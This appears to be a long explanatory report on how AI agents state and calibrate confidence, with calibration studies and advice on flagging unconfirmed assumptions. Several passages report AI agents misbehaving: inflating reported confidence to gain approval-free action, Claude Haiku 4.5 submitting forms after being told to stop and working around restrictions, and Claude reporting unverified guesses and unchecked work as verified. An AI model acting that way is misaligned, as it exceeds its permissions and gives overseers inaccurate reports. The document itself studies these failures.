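An agent minimizes its expected Brier penalty by reporting its true chance of success, but it may still gain from inflating its report if something else depends on that report. Suppose an agent may issue a refund without human approval only if it reports at least a 0.8 chance of success, and its training rewards it for acting alone. If the true chance is 0.6, reporting 0.8 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty. The agent does better by inflating its report if the reward for acting alone is worth more than 0.04. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*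 (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that the scoring rule is no longer strictly proper if an agent gains from approval and approval depends on its reported confidence.

The report must also not influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run. Readers take the forecast into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate. But a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score, even though it raises the true chance to only about 95%. It is wrong by about five points but scores better than any accurate forecast because it makes the outcome more predictable.

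Refund reports can have the same effect. If the agent reports 0.5 confidence that a refund was issued, someone checks the payment system and issues the refund if it is missing. The customer then always gets the money, and 0.5 looks too low. The company can avoid this by scoring the report on whether the refund existed when the agent reported, not on whether the customer was eventually paid. It also has to check the outcome of every report, whatever its confidence score. If it investigates only the low scores, an agent can escape a penalty by reporting high confidence.

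If an agent chooses its claim as well as its confidence score, it can get a perfect Brier score by making a claim that is certainly false and scoring it 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If the agent honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is *p*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one doesn't work, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly scored, would get −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer honestly scored at 0.

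Even when all these conditions hold, a trained model may not give the report that is mathematically best. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different strictly proper rule. Calibration error on new questions ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic rule to 0.095 with a rule that puts most weight on forecasts near 0.5.

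### Likelihood and strength of evidence

In ordinary speech, "confidence" can mean how likely something is or how good the grounds are for thinking so. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a separate term for each. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) uses "likelihood" for the probability of an outcome and reserves "confidence" for how well founded a finding is, given the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. It warns against reading "confidence" as a probability.

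American intelligence agencies follow a similar rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An agent's confidence score is a likelihood as both documents use the term.

The difference matters most in the middle of the scale. After the timeout, the agent might give the refund a score of 0.5 because it has not looked it up, in which case the recipient should do so. Or the agent might have used every tool it has and found a $120 refund in the payment system that could equally belong to this order or another one. The right score is still 0.5, but another lookup would not help, so the recipient should ask the payment company which order the refund belongs to.

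A scoring rule can't distinguish the two cases, since a score of 0.5 gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe the evidence rather than use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. By that standard, the 0.50 in the invented record is a mistake, because it comes only from a timeout. The number is still good enough for a rough comparison of costs, but the recipient also needs to know that nobody has checked.

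The simplest solution is a separate evidence field. King and colleagues attach evidence to each claim, list the steps it came from, and mark it as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. In their example, an agent has repaired a loop in a program. The repaired function ran successfully, which supports the claim that the loop now works. But the agent tried to run the project's full tests and gave up, so the claim remains partly unverified, which a score alone would not show.

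Grades such as "high" and "low" are a poor choice for an agent's evidence field unless someone defines them. NIU, the US National Intelligence University, reports that analysts and agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them. The IPCC's scheme is more detailed, but *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that report authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. An agent can avoid much of this confusion by recording facts in the field, such as "no reply", "tool reply only" or "payment record read". ODNI also asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, what would change a judgement. For the refund, this could be "a lookup by order number".

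### Numbers, bands and words

An agent can express likelihood as a number, as a range or as a word with a defined range. The two official scales translate the invented scores as follows:

| Effect | Score | ODNI term | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order cancelled | 0.99 | Almost certain (95–99%) | Virtually certain (99–100%) |
| Refund went through | 0.50 | Roughly even chance (45–55%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
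| Customer receives the email | 0.70 | Likely (55–80%) | Likely (66–100%) |

Words are easy to read, but their meanings vary between scales. A 60% chance is "likely" to an American intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. A program that receives the word "likely" needs to be told which scale the agent used, and even then it can't tell 0.70 from 0.95 on the IPCC's. Bands make the range explicit but still group cases that a recipient might treat differently. A number avoids both the ambiguity and the grouping, and a program can convert it into a band or a word for a human reader.

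The usual objection to numerical scores is that they are falsely precise, and that an agent that writes 0.73 can't tell 73% from 71%. There is good evidence for this. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

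But this is a reason to use a coarser scale rather than to drop numbers. Dai and Wang found that, for every model, scores from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than scores from 0 to 100, while a scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Changing the end points did not help much. When the permitted range started at 60, the models still gave mostly scores near the top. The tests used questions with known answers, so the best scale for reporting on refunds and emails could be different.

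A 0–20 scale has steps of 0.05 when converted to the range from 0 to 1. Rounding an honest probability to the nearest step raises the expected Brier penalty by less than 0.001. Replacing that probability with the midpoint of the IPCC's "likely" band could add almost 0.03. An agent that uses vague words is still uncertain about the number, and its errors are harder to detect because nobody can show that "probably refunded" was wrong.

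The objection is stronger when an agent has no basis for any number. A blank score with "no reply" in the evidence field is then more honest than 0.5, but an agent could also leave hard cases blank to avoid a penalty. Hathidara's training method counts a missing score as 0.5. A company that used the same rule could let agents leave the field blank without rewarding them for withholding a better estimate.

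## How well agents' confidence scores predict success

When researchers ask an agent for its chance of success, it usually gives a figure well above its actual success rate. The scores can still help a company decide which tasks to check, because many agents give somewhat higher scores to the tasks they complete. The reliability of a score depends partly on its source.

### Four sources of a score

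| Source | What it requires | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states a number | Only the agent's ordinary output | About one line of text per score |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's internal probabilities, and usually past runs with known outcomes | Very little computing |
| Agreement between repeated runs | A task that the agent can repeat without side effects | One more run for each repetition |
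| A separate model that reads the work | The transcript, the result or both | One more model run, short or long |

Asking the agent is the simplest method, and it works with any model.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the tokens it chose had low probabilities, the model may have been close to choosing a different action. High probabilities show only that the model was unlikely to write something else. For example, a model can assign a high probability to calling the refund tool without having any information about whether the refund went through.

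Scoring by agreement takes the most computation. Lin and colleagues note that taking several samples at every step multiplies the computation for the whole run, and that repeating a run can change the outside system. In the invented order example, ten runs could send ten refund requests. The runs may also share a mistake, such as using the same outdated email address. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), agreement did no better than asking the agent for a score. Among the tenth of runs that each method scored highest, 87% were correct when the score came from agreement among ten samples, against 90% when the agent stated it.

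*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) tested a small, separate model that predicts whether a coding agent succeeded using only the text the agent produces. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's own stated scores and 0.82 for a method that uses the agent's token probabilities. A larger model can also inspect the finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) paid about $0.23 for each review of a code change, or $0.52 when they told the reviewer to look for bugs.

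### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour and colleagues ran three frontier models on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it also saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. It could read the code but not run it.

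| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

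Only one estimate in the table is below the true rate. Estimates fell during the work, but they fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, so a drop was almost no help in predicting failure. The reviewer's estimate went back up once it saw a finished change.

Seeing the solution did not help the reviewers rank the tasks either. Their AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, although 100 tasks are too few to show that the earlier estimates were better. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task that failed, an agent added a missing identifier to a list of fields, and an ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

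Searching for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates equally for good and bad changes. It left calibration error at 0.30, whereas a standard statistical correction fitted to the outcomes reduced it to 0.01. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad changes, which would help rank good changes above bad ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

An agent that judges its own work may become more confident as it works. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten older models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues told their second agent to look for signs of confusion, which may explain why its estimates fell instead.

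Agents were similarly overconfident on research tasks. Li and colleagues found that agents' confidence averaged 77% halfway through a run, but only 31% of those runs went on to succeed. Average confidence was still 65% at the end. The scores predicted the outcome much better near the end of a run than early on, for all three ways of asking agents for their confidence.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, leaving 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every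 time. Choosing problems by the model's own forecasts probably widened the gap between forecasts and results, because it favours problems the model overrates. The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

Small models tend to predict their own success less accurately. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

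### Training an agent to forecast its own outcome

Hathidara tested whether training can make an agent's stated confidence a useful predictor of success. His main agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, in three simulated settings: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

At each step, the agent writes an action and then a tag with a number from 0 to 100, its estimated chance of eventually completing the task. When the attempt ends, every step in it receives the same outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The reward for each score is one minus its Brier penalty, the squared difference between the score (as a fraction) and the outcome. If the attempt fails, a score of 0.8 earns 0.36 and a score of 0.2 earns 0.96. Additional, smaller rewards encourage the agent to write the tag correctly and, in some versions, to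 keep its scores away from 0 and 1.

#### Training on recorded attempts

Hathidara first trained the agent on stored attempts, with a separate copy for each setting. The table gives the AUROC on attempts outside the training data.

| Setting | Stated score before training | Stated score after training | Step number and output length alone | Trained score with step and length effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
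| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Before training, the scores were almost useless for predicting success. After training, the highest-scoring 10% of steps were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful attempt.

The fourth column shows that part of this task is easy. A program that knew only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted the outcome better than the trained agent did in two of the three settings. The step number helps because agents stop when they succeed and carry on when they are failing, so most late steps belong to failures. Training did add something beyond step number and length. After Hathidara removed both effects, the trained agent's scores still ranked steps better than chance, while the untrained agent's scores did not.

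The exact form of the reward for the confidence score made little difference. On WebShop, six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training on the task without any reward for the score gave 0.56. One version penalized the absolute difference between the score and the outcome, which encourages an agent to report overly extreme scores. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would barely change if they were too extreme.

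#### Training on live attempts

Hathidara then trained the agent while it worked in ALFWorld. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the training compared each attempt's success and scores with the average for the six. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward.

Much of that fall came from the agent learning that success was rare. It completed about 20% of tasks, but successful attempts were short, so they accounted for only 5.7% of steps. After training, its average confidence score dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that reported 0.057 at every step would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so the best version was slightly better than this constant forecast and the worst was about the same.

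The first three steps give a fairer test, because the step number doesn't predict success there. AUROC in those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the highest-scoring 10% of those steps, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An agent that Hathidara rewarded only for writing the tag correctly showed no clear improvement. None of the versions completed noticeably fewer tasks than the untrained agent.

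### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A low score can mean the task is hard or this attempt is going badly. Hathidara separated the two by comparing scores between tasks and between attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, AUROC between tasks rose from 0.83 to 0.85–0.90, although the rise was statistically clear for only one version. AUROC between attempts at the same task started at 0.61 and did not clearly change.

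The training method helps explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes the scores for that task down at every step, including the first. The agent learns that it tends to fail this kind of task, but it gets no example of a better attempt from six failures. In TextWorld, training improved the comparison between attempts during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

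These results come from small models in text simulations. A 14-billion-parameter version also improved, but by less. Hathidara trained each live version only once, and the comparison of attempts in ALFWorld uses 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training.

A much larger study of coding agents found a similar result. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. They built monitors, separate from the agents, that read the early part of a run and predicted whether it would succeed. After 20,000 tokens, their neural monitor was no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC 0.50, uncertainty range 0.48 to 0.51). By then, agents had already executed tests in 88% of runs in the main data set, so the monitor had substantial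 work to read.

Srinivasan and colleagues also simulated stopping low-scoring attempts and starting again. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting every attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost. Their monitors were given only unfinished work, so someone who reads the final report and result might predict success more accurately.

For the invented order, a low refund score could simply reflect that refunds often go wrong. That would be a good reason to check refunds more often than cancellations, but only weak evidence that this particular refund failed.

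### Scores that drift during a run

Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated scores with a forecast based only on the step number, across four combinations of model and task. Agents had up to six steps to answer each HotpotQA question, which requires combining facts from several documents, and up to 50 steps for each ALFWorld task. The gap in the table is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

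| Agent and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps | Better at ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 | Neither, clearly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 | Stated score |
| Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 | Step number |
| Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 | Step number |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in a run, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 scores. Agents still working at that point were mostly failing, but their confidence scores did not fall to match. An average over the whole run can hide this overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B's overall calibration error was only 0.125 because it combined scores that were too low at the start and too high at the end.

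The step number helped predict success only when runs varied in length. Gemini answered most questions in about three steps, so the step number did no better than chance, and Gemini's stated scores were better predictors. In ALFWorld, the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.53 for the stated score. Llama's stated score had an AUROC of 0.29, well below chance, so its confidence was typically higher in failed attempts than in successful ones.

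The ALFWorld agents also scored each action separately. Those scores were too low throughout, even as the same agents' forecasts for the whole task became far too high. An agent that overrates its chance of completing a task may therefore not overrate its chance of achieving a single effect, such as a refund, so a company has to test each kind of score.

Agents could have low average confidence in their actions and still fail to notice their mistakes. When Qwen3.5-9B took its first wrong step, typically about a third of the way through a run, its average confidence in that action was 0.86. It often recovered its position, but only 10% of the runs with such an error succeeded, because the agent had used too many of its 50 steps undoing the error.

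Lin and colleagues also found that multiplying probabilities across steps underestimated how often a run contained no wrong actions. They used the actual share of correct actions at each step for Qwen3.5-9B, so overconfidence did not affect the result. Multiplying the shares for the first 20 steps implied that 49% of runs would have no wrong actions up to that point, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. The estimates were too low because multiplying treats the steps as independent, while errors tended to occur in the same runs.

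### Using the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, ignore what the agent says about its confidence and use its token probabilities from the entire run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, works as follows:

1. The software saves the probability of each token the agent writes.
2. A program turns these into 48 measurements. They describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, how they look at the first and last steps, and how long the run is.
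3. Using past runs with known outcomes, a simple weighted formula learns which measurements go with success.
4. For a new run, the formula gives a score from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the formula on eight sets of tasks, mostly difficult questions that an agent could use tools to answer. The figures below are for the version that drops measurements that add little.

| Test | Calibration error, stated score | Calibration error, whole run | AUROC, stated score | AUROC, whole run |
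|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest test, the confidence scores became much better calibrated but barely better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The formula may mainly have learned how rarely the agent answered those questions correctly, as Hathidara's agent did in ALFWorld.

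The most useful single measurement usually came from the first or last step, but which measurements mattered varied between tests. On GPQA, the formula gave most weight to measurements from the start and end of the run. On SimpleQA, it spread the weight more evenly across those measurements, changes between steps, and instability within steps.

#### Moving to new tasks

A company may not have enough past runs to fit a separate formula to each kind of task, so Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to one set of tasks and applied it unchanged to another. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the formula fitted to the test's own tasks, then the result for the transferred formula.

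| Fitted to | Applied to | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082, 0.070 | 0.729, 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102, 0.304 | 0.706, 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.055, 0.028 | 0.665, 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031, 0.504 | 0.644, 0.645 |
| Seven other sets combined | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 0.142, 0.118 | 0.686, 0.647 |

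The formula transferred well between the two sets of factual questions and between two sets with short fixed answers, but failed to transfer from simple facts to graduate science. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred formula ranked the answers as well as the one fitted to that test, but its scores were off by about 50 points on average.

A formula fitted to seven datasets had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, the test most like an ordinary agent's work, but a formula fitted to GAIA itself was better at ranking runs by their likelihood of success. The method needs token probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not supply. None of these tests measured whether an action had changed an outside system, so the results may not apply to tasks such as issuing refunds.

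### Ranking tasks or trusting single scores

The evidence is better for using scores to rank tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* proposes a method for estimating confidence from experience. Dropping the 10% of runs that the method scored lowest raised accuracy among the rest by 4.8 points on average. For Gemini 3.5 Flash in AppWorld, the simulated apps that Advani also used, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%, which implies that only about 2% of the dropped runs had succeeded.

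Plain stated scores were nearly as good for this purpose. Checking the lowest-scoring fifth of runs would have caught 45% of all errors using stated scores, or 50% using the new method. That is a good use of a reviewer's time, but about half the errors would still get through, so it suits a company that can tolerate some mistakes and can't check everything.

Ranking conjectures by the model's confidence score also helped in Khaitan and colleagues' test. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had scored at 0.75 or above (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The one conjecture it scored at 0.90 remained open. A mathematician choosing where to spend effort would do better to start with the high scores, but could still expect most of those attempts to fail.

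A company has to correct a single score against its own records before using it as a probability. This doesn't take many records. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, a correction fitted to 25 runs with known outcomes improved calibration about three quarters of the time, and one fitted to 200 runs almost always did. More records did not improve the ranking. The failed transfers in Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that the company should refit the correction when the kind of task changes. It should probably also refit it when the model changes.

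Telling the agent about its past results is a poor substitute for this correction. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming jobs, chosen so that each model could do half of them. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models saw the result of each job they accepted, yet every model kept predicting success more than half the time. Their decisions to accept or decline were reasonable given those predictions, so they lost money because their scores were inflated.

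Even a corrected score describes a group of reports. If reports like this one are right 60% of the time, the company can expect about 40 in every 100 refunds to be missing, but it still doesn't know whether this customer has been paid. When an agent can look up the refund, the lookup is more useful than any of these scores. A score is more useful for the email, which no tool can confirm.

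## Flags for unconfirmed assumptions

If the invented record shows only a score of 0.70 beside the email, the recipient knows that the customer may not have received it, but not why. Part of the doubt comes from the unconfirmed assumption that the address in the old record is still the customer's. A flag puts this assumption in the report, where somebody can correct it. The flag is right even if the address turns out to be correct, because the agent had seen nothing that confirmed it.

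### Assumptions, scores, questions and gaps

An agent can be highly confident in a conclusion that depends on one unchecked premise. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which covers their testing and risks (Anthropic, 2026), describes an engineer who was planning a change to a software development kit with Claude's help. Claude stated that the kit's users run it through a program called Node, so two search tools would not be built in, but the kit did include them. A high confidence score would have looked reasonable because the conclusion followed from the premise. The mistake came to light because the engineer disputed the claim.

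| Entry in the report | What it records | Example from the order |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed assumption | A premise the agent relied on without checking it or being told it | The address in the old record is still the customer's |
| Low score | An estimate that an event is doubtful, whatever the reason | 0.50 for the refund |
| Open question | Something the agent has not settled and has not acted on | Whether the refund went through |
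| Known gap | Missing work or an error that the transcript shows | The agent did not look up the refund after the timeout |

An open question becomes an assumption once the agent acts on an unconfirmed answer. If the agent tells the customer in the email that the $120 is on its way, it has assumed that the refund went through, and the email needs a second flag.

### What assumptions are about

Sorting assumptions by subject is useful because the subject largely determines who can confirm them. The examples here, except the address, are variations on the invented run.

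| Object | Example | Who or what can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | "Cancel the order" includes the item that has already shipped | The user |
| Facts about the environment | The address in the old record is still the customer's | The current customer record, or the customer |
| Permission | The agent may refund $120 without a manager's approval | The refund policy, or a manager |
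| How a tool behaves | The refund tool doesn't send the customer an email of its own | The tool's documentation, or a harmless trial |

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides missing task information into goals, context and constraints, which correspond roughly to the first three rows. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that research agents should distinguish uncertainty they can resolve by searching further from information that only the user has. If a user hasn't stated a wish, an agent will still be guessing at it however much material it finds.

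Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how assumptions about tools and permission can go wrong. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page before the final submission.

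In a separate evaluation, the same model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Its instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. Either way, the model acted as though it could do anything its instructions didn't forbid.

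Flags would not have prevented most of the other cases. Anthropic attributes them to "persistence", which the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* explains as working around a restriction when the model can't complete a task as given. An agent that works around a restriction it knows about isn't making an assumption that someone could correct.

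### What a flag should contain

A useful flag has four parts. For the email, they could be:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The address in the old record is still the customer's |
| What depends on it | The customer learns about the cancellation and refund, and nobody else reads the order details |
| Why it was not checked | The agent did not open the current customer record |
| How to check it | Compare the address with the current record, or phone the customer |

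A sentence such as "I assumed the contact details were correct" leaves the recipient to work out which details the agent meant, where it got them and whether anything had already been sent.

When a flag lists what depends on an assumption, people have to redo only those parts if the assumption is wrong. For example, if the address is wrong, somebody has to resend the email, but the cancellation can stand. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) builds this into a tool for writing programs. The model writes a structured list of its assumptions alongside the code, in six categories such as data format, security and error handling. When a user changes an assumption, the tool rewrites only the code that depends on it.

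Giving the reason for not checking an assumption can also expose a bad excuse. Anthropic's system card includes examples of where this could help. In 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, the company found 41 (4.6%) in which Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. In one, Claude was monitoring a software release and reported that it was healthy, with "no error signal at all", after checking for only one possible error. When it later investigated the resulting incident, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. It also blamed the incident for an unrelated problem, although the timestamps would have shown that the problem began before the release.

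If Claude had used a flag in the first report, it would have written that the release was healthy assuming no other kind of error had occurred. It would have had no good reason to give under "why it was not checked", since the other errors were easy to look up. In another session, Claude described a code change as "verified by tonight's run" although it had edited the code after that run. It assumed, without saying so, that the later edits had broken nothing.

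Anthropic used Claude itself to search the sessions for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. A guess that turned out to be right would probably not have stood out, so the 4.6% is not the rate at which Claude makes unchecked assumptions.

### Check, ask, flag or proceed silently

An agent that notices an assumption can check it, ask someone, proceed and flag it, or proceed silently. The best choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be false, how much harm it would do if false, and the time and effort each option takes.

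Suppose the old address has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong address causes $40 of harm. (The email's score of 0.70 is lower than 0.95 because it also covers other problems, such as spam filters.) The expected loss is 0.05 × $40 = $2. Looking up the current record costs $0.10, and interrupting the person who assigned the task to ask costs $5 of their time. For simplicity, assume that looking up the record or asking catches every error. Reading a flag costs $0.20 of the recipient's attention and lets them catch half the errors before any harm is done.

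| Response | Cost of the response | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | $0.10 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Ask | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Proceed and flag | $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Proceed silently | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Looking up the address is easily the best choice, and asking about it costs more than the problem it would prevent. Flagging the address is $0.80 better than saying nothing, but an agent that flags an address it could have looked up leaves a ten-cent job for the recipient.

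In general, a response is better than silence if

*p* × *H* × *r* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the assumption is false, *H* is the harm if it is, *r* is the share of errors the response catches and *c* is what the response costs. With $40 at stake, the lookup is worth making if the chance of error is above 0.25%, the flag if it is above 1% and the question if it is above 12.5%. If the agent has no way to look up the address, the flag is the cheapest response between 1% and 24%, and asking is cheapest above that.

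These figures are invented, and real ones vary widely. A question may take a few seconds to answer in a live chat but hold up an overnight job until morning. The agent's own estimate of *p* is also unreliable, because agents often overestimate their success. A company would get a better estimate by checking its own records for how often old addresses turn out to be wrong.

The harm also grows with the amount of later work that depends on the assumption. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied coding agents that handled a series of requests, each building on their earlier work. After a single unverified mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points, nearly tripling. The requests that followed mistakes were harder, which explains some of the rise, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from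 the developers' own code. Each additional unverified mistake roughly doubled the odds of failure. An assumption at the start of a long task is therefore worth more effort to check than the same assumption at the end.

Some researchers would not accept a flag as a substitute for a question. *LHAW* (2026), a method for testing agents on long tasks with missing information, records "false confidence" when an agent should have asked for clarification but proceeded on an assumption, even a stated one, without seeking validation. This rule would be too strict for the email if a question costs $5 and prevents a $2 loss. It works much better when the agent needs permission. If refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, an agent shouldn't issue one for $120 just because managers approve 95% of them, even if it flags the assumption afterwards.

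### Actions that cannot be undone

A flag in the final report helps only if the reader can still do something about the error. If the email contains private details and the address now belongs to a stranger, the harm is done once the stranger reads it. Suppose that harm is $400 and nothing can reduce it afterwards. Proceeding silently has an expected loss of $20, and adding a flag raises it to $20.20 because the warning comes too late to use. A $5 question is now well worth asking if the agent can't look up the address itself.

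The flag might still lead the company to warn the customer or stop using the old record, but it can prevent the original harm only if the agent raises it before acting. Similarly, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the form, a note about the expected confirmation page would have been useful only before the click.

An agent can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and acting on an assumption by making the action reversible. It could save the email as a draft, or schedule it for an hour later and show the user the flag in the meantime. The customer waits a little longer, but the user only has to respond if something looks wrong. If the action can't be delayed, the agent should do the reversible parts of the task first and ask before doing the rest.

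### How often agents ask or disclose

Agents given incomplete instructions usually proceed without mentioning what is missing. Wen and colleagues first studied what people leave out of their questions. They used two weeks of conversations in which three junior researchers reworded questions to a research agent until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first. People most often left out scope, such as a time period or population, followed by exact technical terms and preferences about the answer.

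They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets and gave both versions to three research agents. The table shows the results for ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, with all of these details removed. Quality measures, from 0 to 1, how well the answer met the requirements of the complete question.

| Agent | Asked, % | Stated an assumption, % | Did neither, % | Quality, complete question | Quality, incomplete question |
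|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 0.840 | 0.334 |

Disclosure varied a lot between test sets. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of runs and Tongyi-DR in 18%.

The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not fall significantly, so a reader who checked the sources would not have noticed the problem. One question asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question did not mention the operation, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its quality score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Each claim could have had a high and accurate confidence score even though the answer was about the wrong patients.

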